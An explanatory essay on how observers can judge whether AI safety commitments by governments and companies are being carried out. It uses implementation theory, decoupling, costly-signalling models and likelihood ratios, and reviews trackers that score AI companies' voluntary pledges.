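# Leading indicators that an AI safety commitment is being carried out

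## What it takes to carry out a safety commitment

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a government or a company to address the risks of AI. Commitments range from specific promises, such as testing how much each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, to general ones, such as developing AI responsibly. Some are legally binding, and many are voluntary. The best-known voluntary commitments include the list that leading AI companies agreed with the White House in July 2023 and the pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

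Announcing a safety commitment takes little time or money, but carrying one out takes funding, staff and often a new law, and can take a government years. In the meantime, voters, journalists, rival companies and other governments have to judge from partial evidence whether the commitment will be kept.

An *implemented commitment* is one whose maker is doing what it promised. A *paper commitment* exists in statements, plans or formal structures but changes little in practice. Both terms describe conduct, regardless of motive. A ministry that sincerely meant to open a testing institute but never found the staff has still made a paper commitment. Many real cases fall in between, such as a company that tests its flagship models but releases smaller ones untested.

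A *leading indicator* is an observable sign, available before the result, that changes the probability that the maker will carry out the commitment. A *lagging indicator* measures the result. Both terms are common in industrial safety. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains them for chemical plants. It describes a leading indicator as a routine check that people are doing the key safety tasks as intended, and a lagging indicator as a sign that a desired safety outcome was not achieved.

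### The chain from promise to result

A safety commitment goes through five steps between its announcement and its result: a plan, legal authority, money, people and activity. Most of these steps leave evidence that an outsider can look up. Two invented examples of such commitments are a government's promise to set up an institute to test AI models and a company's promise to test its own models before release.

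| Step | Trace of the government's institute | Trace of the company's testing |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Speech, press release, summit declaration | Blog post, signature on a joint pledge |
| Plan | Strategy paper with a date, a lead ministry and a cost | Safety framework: a published policy on how the company will test for and limit severe risks |
| Legal authority | Statute, decree or ministerial order | Board resolution, or a named officer with the power to hold back a release |
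| Money | Budget line, then payments in the public accounts | Seldom visible, apart from the odd contract with an outside tester |
| People | Appointment of a director, job advertisements, headcount | Job advertisements, a named head of testing, departures |
| Activity | Access agreements with AI companies, test reports | Test results in the documents that accompany a new model |
| Result | Developers fix dangerous flaws that the institute found | The company delays or changes a model because of a test |

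The two cases differ most in the middle rows. A democratic government can hardly create a power or spend money without publishing something, because parliaments pass statutes and budgets in public. An observer can therefore follow the institute from step to step and notice when it stops. A company mostly keeps its testing budget private, along with who inside can hold back a launch. The public mostly sees the pledge and the policy document at the start, and then whatever the company publishes when it releases the model.

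The company also writes most of those traces itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in current AI governance, describes the voluntary commitments as self-referential throughout, because the companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, interpret the results, and revise the commitments unilaterally. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave only five of sixteen companies credit for reporting safety evaluations.

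Real cases do not always follow the order of the table. A ministry can open a testing unit with borrowed staff and ask for a statute afterwards. A company may have tested its models for years before it promised to. It then keeps its promise without changing what it does, so any count of kept promises will make the company look slightly better than it should.

### Why the result often comes too late

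Waiting for the outcome can be a dangerous way to check whether a safety commitment was kept, even though the outcome is the surest evidence. HSE warns managers that discovering a weak control through a major incident is "too late and too costly", and adds that chance alone often decides whether a failure ends in a minor or a catastrophic outcome. The Baker panel, which examined safety at BP's US refineries, similarly found that reliance on after-the-fact measures had impaired BP's ability to detect worsening conditions (quoted in Hopkins, 2009, *Thinking about process safety*).

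If the company in the example skipped its tests, the public might not find out until millions of people were using the model. If the company had also released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone could have copied them, and the company would have no way to recall the copies. Evidence about the government's institute could also come too late, because the models that prompted the promise may be out of use by the time the institute's first full year of results is in.

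Sometimes there is no result to look at, because a successful safety measure produces an absence of harm, which could also be due to luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untested models would cause a disaster in 2% of years and tested models in 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster is then about 90% without testing and 95% with it, so five such years would barely help an observer tell whether developers were testing their models.

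The comparison with chemical plants is limited because HSE wrote its guide for managers, who can check for themselves whether a valve works, whereas people watching an AI commitment mostly see what governments and companies disclose. The guide also pairs each leading indicator with a lagging one, which it calls "dual assurance". Leading indicators let people act before the result arrives, but someone still has to compare them with later results to learn whether they were reliable.

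### Programmes that need many agreements

*The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975), an early paper on how governments carry out decisions, says that implementation begins only after a legislature has passed a law and committed funds. By this definition, an institute that never gets a budget is not a failed implementation, because implementation never began. For someone who wants to know whether the institute will ever test a model, the distinction matters mainly because the two kinds of failure become visible at different times. A missing law or budget is easy to spot within a year or two, while a programme that has both and then stalls looks healthy for much longer.

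The classic case of a stalled programme comes from Oakland, California. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), the political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky followed a project of the US Economic Development Administration. The agency meant to create permanent jobs for minority residents by paying for an aircraft hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, recounts that the money was available, local actors seemed well disposed and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": many participants had to give approvals and clearances, and then stick to what they had agreed.

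They calculated that if a programme needs *n* separate agreements, each with an independent probability *p* of success, all of them succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 70 agreements, that is about 49% if each has a 99% chance of success, under 3% if each has a 95% chance, and about one in six million if each has an 80% chance. A programme can therefore fail even if nobody opposes it.

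Many large programmes work, though hardly any would if that were the whole truth. Bowen's 1982 reply kept the probability theory but changed the assumptions about how officials behave. An official who hears "no" can ask again. If each attempt at an agreement has an independent 80% chance of success, three attempts raise the chance to 99.2%, and the chance of getting all 70 agreements rises from one in six million to about 57%. Officials can also bundle agreements. Seventy agreements at 95% each are very unlikely to all succeed, but ten packages at 95% each have about a 60% chance of all succeeding. Early agreements can also make later ones more likely. Bowen's last tactic, cutting the policy down until it passes, deserves some suspicion here because it can leave little of the original commitment.

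None of these figures is a forecast. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the original model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. O'Toole thinks that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. Their evidence also comes from one project in one city. But the argument is useful even without exact numbers, because it draws attention to how many separate consents a commitment still needs and whether there is time to seek them a second time.

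The testing institute needs consent from the finance ministry, the legislature, whoever controls public-sector pay, a supplier of computing power, and each AI company whose models it hopes to examine. If it needed twelve such consents and had a 95% chance of getting each one, it would have a 54% chance of getting them all on the first attempt. Repeated attempts would improve those odds considerably, but each takes months, during which the models change. The company that promises to test its own models needs far fewer consents because one management controls the staff, the computers and the launch date, so the difficulty of joint action is a poor excuse if it fails to keep its promise.

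### Decoupling

A better explanation for that company is *decoupling*, a term from the sociology of organisations for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's purpose. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), whose examples include schools and hospitals. They argued that an organisation's survival depends on efficiency when outsiders can easily judge its output, and more on looking legitimate when they can't. To look legitimate, it adopts the departments, officers and procedures that society expects of it. These structures often fit the daily work badly. They are general while the work is specific, they cost money, and they sometimes contradict each other. Close inspection would put the mismatch on record, so the organisation keeps inspection light and lets its work diverge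 from its formal structure.

Meyer and Rowan listed the habits that go with this. Organisations make their goals vague, keep performance data out of sight and treat evaluation as a formality. Hospitals, in their example, try to ignore information on cure rates. They also included safety departments among the units that organisations value by outside standards, whether or not the units measurably contribute to output. An AI company's safety work fits the theory's conditions uncomfortably well, because outsiders strongly approve of its existence but can hardly assess it.

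That paper is theoretical, and decoupling is hard to measure because it consists of what organisations do not do. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) measured it in share buybacks. From the late 1980s, investors pressed large US corporations to show that managers were accountable to shareholders, and many announced that they would buy back a set number of their own shares, without giving an exact date. Westphal and Zajac compared the number of shares companies announced with the number they then bought. Under the companies' earlier plans, an average of 57% of the announced shares went unbought. Share prices had tended to rise on the announcement anyway, and finance studies of the period did not account for the possibility that companies might fail to follow through.

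Companies followed through less when the chief executive had more power over the board, and when their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had left their own plans unfulfilled. The effect of the chief executive's power is statistically solid but rather small. A typical difference in that power lowered yearly share purchases by about a twentieth of their average. The 57% should not be used as a base rate for AI, meaning the share of comparable commitments that were carried out. Safety tests are harder to count than shares, which if anything makes decoupling easier for an AI company. The finding that does apply to AI is that a company can have a formal, board-approved, publicly announced plan and still do less than half of what it said.

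Not every such gap is deceit. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that, under identical pressure, companies' practice diverged from their policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the company, the gap was sometimes intended and sometimes emerged without being planned. An observer who looks only for signs of insincerity will miss the unintended gaps.

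The failure described so far is a policy that nobody practises. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that growing demands for accountability have made another failure more common and more consequential, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the practice does not serve its purpose. They call this a gap between means and ends, as distinct from a gap between policy and practice. The example company might run every promised test on time, but the tests might be unable to detect the danger in question. The institute might publish careful reports that no developer acts on.

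This second gap is a problem for leading indicators. Bromley and Powell expect organisations that suffer from it to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. An outside observer would see new committees, revised frameworks and larger compliance teams, which also suggest that a commitment is on track. Research on corporate social responsibility has faced the same problem, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a shift from asking whether companies carry out such activities to asking what the activities achieve. Budgets, hiring and contracts can show whether a company or ministry is doing what it promised, but to learn whether the work serves its purpose, an observer has to find a decision that the work changed, such as a launch delayed because of a test result.

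## What makes a signal tell real commitments from empty ones

Budgets, hiring and contracts are usually better evidence of a real commitment than a press release, partly because they cost more. But high spending isn't enough, since a government can spend a fortune hosting an AI summit and never test a model. An observer needs to compare organisations that intend to keep their promise with those that don't, looking at how much the signal costs each group and how often each group sends it. Economic theory covers the costs, and elementary statistics covers the frequencies.

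### Spence's condition

The theory began with a model of hiring in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can't observe how productive applicants are but can observe how much education they have. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), Spence isolated the effect of signaling by assuming that education makes nobody more productive, but that productive people get through it with less effort, money or time. If employers pay educated applicants more, productive people study, and the others decide that the higher wage isn't worth the trouble. Employers are then right to believe that educated people are more productive, even though education didn't make them so.

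In a version from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, a worker's output equals his ability, and education costs him 8 divided by that ability. Suppose one worker has an ability of 2 and another of 5, and employers pay educated workers 5 and everyone else 2. Education then raises a worker's wage by 3, which is more than the 1.6 it costs the abler worker but less than the 4 it would cost the other, so only the abler worker studies.

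Let *B* be what an organisation gains when outsiders believe its promise. A sincere organisation gives up less than *B* to send a *separating signal*, and an insincere one gives up more than *B*, so only the sincere organisation finds the signal worth sending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI company from the earlier example would gain $10 million a year if customers and regulators believed that it tests its models. A blog post saying so costs $20,000 whether or not the company means it, so every company publishes one. A testing team costs $12 million a year. A company that intends to test has to hire that team anyway, so its only extra expense is perhaps $500,000 to let outsiders see the team. A company that doesn't intend to test would have to spend $12 million on the team to gain $10 million, so it won't hire one. Having a team is therefore good evidence that a company intends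 to test.

Small changes in these numbers weaken the evidence. If a large government contract raises *B* to $15 million, the insincere company hires the team too. Testers are often machine-learning engineers who can also do product development, and if that work is worth $5 million, the cost of faking falls to $7 million. Hiring is therefore weaker evidence when a company has a lot to gain from being believed or can easily give the new staff other work.

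An expensive signal can also fail to show whether a company is keeping its commitment. If the company gives $12 million to universities for safety research, the gift costs it the same whether or not it tests its own models, because testing doesn't require the gift. The research may be valuable, but the donation is weak evidence that the company runs the tests.

In another possible outcome of Spence's model, employers attach no meaning to education, so they pay everyone according to average productivity and nobody has a reason to study. Similarly, a company that runs every promised safety test may have little reason to publish the size of its testing team if no customer or regulator asks about it, so an observer can't infer much from its silence.

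All this assumes that sincere and insincere organisations gain equally from being believed, which may be wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that accepting a loss up front would do little to convince those rivals. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being trusted, because trust also gives it time to reach a dominant position. It will therefore accept any loss that a restrained state would accept. Few safety pledges involve stakes like that, but a company that plans to skip its tests and launch early might well value light regulation more than a careful company does. If being believed is worth $20 million to the careless company, it will hire the $12 million team.

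### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists adapted signalling theory to threats and promises between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their word credible. They can *sink costs* by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking.

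A pure sunk cost is gone whatever the sender does next, so it can reveal the sender's intentions but not change them. A tied-hands signal can change them because it alters the sender's incentives. A minister who was only half serious about an AI testing institute may build it because abandoning it has become embarrassing. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now typically treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms, though a single act can involve both.

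A public promise to test every model ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice a breach and punish it. Suppose that skipping the tests saves the company $12 million, that the public has a one-in-five chance of finding out, and that exposure would cost the company $30 million. The expected penalty is $6 million, so the company gains by breaking its promise. If outside testers raise the chance of exposure to three in five, the expected penalty for breaking the same promise rises to $18 million, and the company does better to keep its word.

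The evidence that audiences punish broken promises is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that the prospect of such punishment can make assurances credible. Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that this prospect had played a crucial role in any of them. Safety pledges are more like the share buybacks described earlier than like threats of war. Investors tended to reward buyback announcements even though companies often left much of the plan unfulfilled. It seems unwise to assume that an AI company would suffer much for quietly dropping a test it had promised.

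### Costs that come later, and costs that come back

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two properties gives four mechanisms. The two new ones are *instalment costs*, which the sender will incur in future whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which the sender incurs now but can offset by following through.

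CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example from the CSET report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
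| Instalment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender offsets some of the cost | Investments in AI models that are easier to interpret |

The classification is useful, but some of the examples don't fit it well. A testing facility makes later testing cheaper, so by Quek's definition it is at least partly a reducible cost. The report also defines costly signals in general as those where the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but leaves out sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

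Quek's concept of reducible costs best explains why early spending and hiring are informative. In his account, a state can signal resolve by prepaying part of the cost of fighting, for example by buying weapons it would need in a war anyway. He compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Similarly, a government that has bought computers for its testing institute has already paid part of the cost of keeping its promise. If it abandons the institute, it wastes whatever it can't resell or use elsewhere.

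Most real signals combine several mechanisms. Quek's main example is a US nuclear base on an ally's territory, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an instalment cost. He estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year, while building the special infrastructure at all of them cost $384 million in total. An AI testing institute probably has a similar mix of costs, with a visible opening followed by years of salaries. Quek adds that a sender can sometimes stop paying its instalments, which makes them a promise that itself needs backing. A government's announcement of five years of funding for its institute is a promise of this kind.

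Quek also ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory. He varied the type and size of the cost to the country, with size on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

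These experiments measured people's beliefs, which can be wrong. In an earlier experimental game, Quek randomly gave some senders more resolve than others. The more resolved senders sank costs more often, so the signal did carry information. But receivers were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. Anyone choosing indicators for AI commitments should therefore weigh how often a signal proves right far more than how impressive it looks.

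### Holding back a model

The third case study in the CSET report shows how hard it is for outsiders to assess a signal. It compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their large language models. OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and tests, alongside GPT-4. According to the report, the card was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already pushed competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report describes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost that made its safety commitments more credible. Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so loyalty to the company can't explain the report's conclusion.

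Delaying a release is expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that AI companies recover a significant part of the cost of training a leading model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. By Spence's reasoning, a careless company should be reluctant to give up those months.

When a company delays a launch for safety, outsiders can't see when it would otherwise have launched. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that selected partners got access so that they could strengthen their defences first. A comment in the newsletter *AI #162* noted that Anthropic also called the model very expensive to serve and was working to make it more efficient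 before any general release. Both reasons can be true, but to the extent that cost would have delayed the model anyway, Anthropic sacrificed less by waiting, and the delay is weaker evidence about its safety commitments.

Even a real sacrifice shows only what the organisation wanted at the time. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In standard models, a sender's intentions stay fixed, but in practice leaders and their aims change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its flagship pledge to pause the development or delay the release of new models if its safety measures lagged behind. Its earlier restraint with Claude may have been sincere but still a poor guide to what it would promise three years later.

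### The statistical test

Signalling theory is about intentions, but even a sincere commitment can fail for lack of staff or agreement. Many useful traces also aren't meant as signals. A job advertisement, for example, is meant to fill a job. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the general point that not all signals are intentional.

LessWrong's *Signaling* quotes a broader definition, under which an action is a signal if the truth of its message makes the action "more likely or less costly". The "less costly" condition is Spence's, while "more likely" is a statistical test that an observer can apply without knowing anyone's motives.

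A signal's *sensitivity* is the share of implemented commitments in which it appears. Its *false positive rate* is the share of commitments that exist only on paper in which it appears. Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the signal appears among implemented commitments as among paper ones. A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it can't help tell them apart.

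Suppose that 50 of 100 pledges were carried out and the other 50 were not. A plan was published for 45 of the pledges that were carried out and 40 of those that were not. The government paid out money for 30 of the pledges that were carried out and 5 of those that were not.

| Signal | Appears among 50 implemented | Appears among 50 paper | Likelihood ratio if present | Chance of implementation if present | Likelihood ratio if absent | Chance of implementation if absent |
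|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | 45 | 40 | 1.125 | 53% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Money paid out | 30 | 5 | 6 | 86% | 0.44 | 31% |

The percentages come from multiplying the odds before seeing the signal by the likelihood ratio, then converting the result to a probability. Half of the pledges are implemented, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. Money paid out raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or 86%. The published plan raises them only to 1.125 to 1, or 53%, although 90% of the implemented pledges had a published plan. People who list what successful programmes had in common will tend to find signals like the plan, because they don't count the failures that also had one.

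A missing signal is measured by a separate ratio, the share of implemented commitments that lack the signal divided by the share of paper commitments that lack it. A lower ratio is a worse sign. The ratio is 0.5 for a plan (10% divided by 20%) and 0.44 for money (40% divided by 90%). A missing plan is therefore almost as bad a sign as missing money, even though having a plan is almost no evidence that a commitment is being implemented. Missing plans are less common, since only 15 of the 100 pledges lack a plan, while 65 have had no money.

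The significance of a missing signal also depends on when it is checked. Suppose that after six months the government had paid out money for only 6 of the 50 pledges it would eventually implement, and for 1 of the 50 it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio for money would still be 6, but a pledge without money would have a 47% chance of implementation, only slightly below the initial 50%. A journalist who concludes that a commitment has failed because no money has been paid out within six months is probably judging too early.

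The calculations so far have used a base rate of 50%. If only 20% of comparable pledges succeed, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and a payment raises them to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of success. If no money is paid, the chance falls to 10%. A payment that justifies confidence in a pledge with a 50% base rate can therefore justify only cautious optimism in one with a 20% base rate.

Real likelihood ratios would be much less certain than these. If the 100 pledges were a random sample from a larger set, the usual 95% confidence interval for the money ratio would run from about 2.5 to 14. For the plan it would run from about 0.95 to 1.33, so the data couldn't rule out that plans are useless as a signal. It is hard to find 100 AI safety pledges that are similar enough to compare and old enough to judge. Assessors also have to judge them without looking at the signal. If they count a pledge as implemented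 partly because the government paid out money, money will seem to predict implementation better than it does.

### Choosing what to watch

In the absence of good likelihood ratios for AI commitments, an observer has to choose signals by their practical features. Four are worth checking:

- **Lead time:** how long before the result the signal appears.
- **Observability:** whether an outsider can find the signal and check it.
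- **Cost of faking:** what an organisation would lose by producing the signal without doing what it promised. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls a related property "fakeability", meaning how difficult it is to send a signal without performing the associated action.
- **Closeness to the promised action:** how few steps remain between the signal and the thing itself.

Hardly any signal does well on all four. Lead time and closeness conflict almost by definition. A government might publish a strategy for its testing institute after three months, appoint a director after nine and release the first test report after thirty. The report is by far the best evidence, but it comes too late for a legislator who has to decide within a year whether voluntary testing is enough or the country needs a binding law. That legislator should rely on the director's appointment and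 the first salary payments and accept a higher risk of being wrong, while an auditor with no such deadline can wait for the report.

For companies, the signals closest to the promised action are often the hardest to observe. Companies rarely publish internal records of a launch delayed by a bad test result, and some of their reasons are legitimate. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could itself be dangerous, and CSET lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. That leaves observers with things that are easy to count, such as policies, committees and pages of documentation, which a company can add to without testing anything. Public attention can make this worse, because organisations start to produce whatever outsiders count.

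Making a signal more expensive to fake can also shut out sincere organisations that are short of money. A large AI company can pay three outside firms to test each model, while a start-up with the same intentions may not be able to afford one. In Spence's terms, the signal now costs the sincere sender more than *B*. Its statistical sensitivity has fallen, so its absence is weaker evidence of an empty commitment. An observer comparing a small country's testing institute with a large country's should look at spending relative to what was promised, since the absolute amount mostly reflects the size of the country.

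## How trackers score AI companies' commitments

To calculate likelihood ratios like those in the previous section, an observer needs a list of past commitments, each marked as kept or not kept. For AI companies, the closest thing to such a list comes from *trackers*, published assessments that score organisations on whether they keep their commitments. The best-known trackers cover between seven and sixteen companies each, and some of them measure something other than whether commitments were kept.

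### The White House commitments, item by item

The most detailed tracker is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, who scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments: to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), share information about risks with governments and other companies, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

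The White House never specified what would count as keeping these promises, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no items, with two to seven per commitment. For example, the seventh commitment includes the phrase "empowering trust and safety teams". A company earned that point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

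The scorers accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored news reports, leaks and outside analyses. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call that substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. Two people who each said yes to a random half of the items would agree 50% of the time, so 76% is about halfway between guesswork and perfect agreement. An average over 30 items can still be reliable at that level of agreement, but many of the single answers must be debatable.

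On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, the promise most directly concerned with dangerous models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

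The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with 92%, but that figure is misleading. Eight of them had no model that produced audio or images, and the scorers gave them full marks by default. The scorers also gave the software company Palantir full marks for protecting model weights in their detailed tables, because as far as they knew it didn't develop frontier models, but they counted it as a zero in their summary. Giving Palantir full marks instead of zero raises the average for protecting weights from 17% to 23%. Half of the 14 points that Palantir earns in the tables are for promises that didn't apply to it. Dropping such items from the count would make more sense, and would lower Palantir's score from 47% to 30%.

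Other points were easy to get. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market them. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. In two cases, the scorers more or less accepted a new promise as evidence that a company had kept an earlier one. Adobe earned a point for launching a scheme to teach AI literacy and other skills to 30 million learners by 2030, and OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research by writing its safety framework.

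### What a zero means

A zero in this record means that the scorers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Salesforce got a zero for internal red-teaming even though it had reported 19 such exercises, because nothing it published showed that they covered the kinds of risk named in the commitment. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept the others without telling anyone.

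A zero is stronger evidence that a company broke its promise when companies that keep that promise usually publish evidence of it. Suppose half of all companies protect their model weights as promised, but only 30% of those describe their security in public, because the details could help a thief. A zero then lowers the chance that a company kept its promise only from 50% to 41%. Now suppose half of all companies keep their promise to report publicly on their models, and the scorers find the reports of 95% of those. A zero then lowers the chance from 50% to 5%.

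The 53% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate. If the companies deserved every point, they carried out at least 53% of the items, and the other 47% are a mix, in unknown proportions, of promises they broke and promises they kept but didn't document. Some points were generous, so the true minimum could be slightly lower.

An alternative is to ask the companies directly. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* did this a year after the first companies signed, and six of the seven replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers, which is mildly reassuring. But both relied on what the companies chose to reveal, so they could easily have missed the same things.

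### Do early signatories keep more promises?

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while other companies averaged 41%. If these patterns held for future pledges, an observer could predict a lot about companies' scores on the day a pledge was announced from who signed first and who belongs to the forum.

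The two patterns overlap almost entirely, because six of the seven July signatories are also the forum's six members. The seventh, a start-up called Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is too little evidence to settle the matter, but nothing in the data suggests that signing early makes a difference by itself.

Forum members scored higher partly because the scorers gave them points for sharing information through the forum. This explains little of the gap between members and non-members, which shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30 without the two items concerned. Company size doesn't explain much of it either, since Apple came last and Nvidia got only 50%.

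The type of business is a better explanation. The July version of the commitments suited the companies signing it, because it applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others, nearly all made by those companies. A company such as Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and testing to other developers, had less of its own to test and less to report. Wang and colleagues also suspect the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. They doubt extra time explains the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

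Forum membership might still be a rough guide to which companies will be able to show that they acted on the next pledge. It doesn't help distinguish between the leading developers, because all six members scored between 67% and 83%. It has also been a weak advance signal so far, because Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after they signed the commitments and only seven months before the scorers stopped collecting evidence.

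### What the other trackers measure

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scores companies' promises rather than their actions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

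The marks are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low marks may be natural for such a young field. But they also calculated that copying the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would earn a company 54%, three times the median. The typical framework therefore leaves out a lot that some competitor has already put in writing. For example, only Anthropic's framework described in any detail an executive whose job is to manage risk.

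A company could raise its score by writing a bolder framework and then ignoring it, and the researchers warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. So these scores can't be used to test whether an indicator works, but they are better suited to being an indicator themselves. Someone could check in a few years whether companies with high-scoring frameworks in 2025 went on to do more of what they had promised. A framework's score would certainly be a better candidate than its existence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and noted that the number had more than doubled within the year, but that growth looks less impressive when the frameworks are judged by SaferAI's criteria.

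The 2024 Seoul pledge is easier to track because it came with a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, graded all 16 original signatories when the deadline arrived. It found that ten had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−.

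This is probably the closest any tracker has come to a clear record of kept and broken promises, since anyone can check whether a document exists on a given date. The letter grades are less clear because they also reflect how good the policies are. But a record that stops at the deadline can't distinguish companies that deliver late from those that never deliver. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among the ten that fell short in February but had published a framework by the end of the year.

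The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, including safety benchmark scores, lobbying and military contracts. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

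Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't trace a C back to a particular promise. Much of the evidence is also unrelated to promises. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and a company that kept all its commitments could still do badly on both.

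The Future of Life Institute's survey collects information that companies haven't published, but it relies on companies to assess themselves. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify their answers and has to assume they are truthful. In the winter 2025 edition, it listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on xAI's survey response. By summer 2026, xAI had stopped answering and its entry had dropped to "implementation is in progress". Z.ai's entry changed from having a published framework to not having one. The institute was probably working from different evidence, since it seems unlikely that xAI dismantled half of its safety measures in between. If so, the changes are weak evidence about either company's conduct.

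AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that AI companies could take to prevent a catastrophe, weighted them by importance, and scored seven companies on the public evidence. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that "I don't feel great about the numbers" and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He also built a companion site, announced in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, to analyse the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. It addressed the gap between means and ends described earlier, where a company runs the promised tests but the tests can't detect the danger. He stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

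| Tracker | What it scores | Evidence | Range of scores | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
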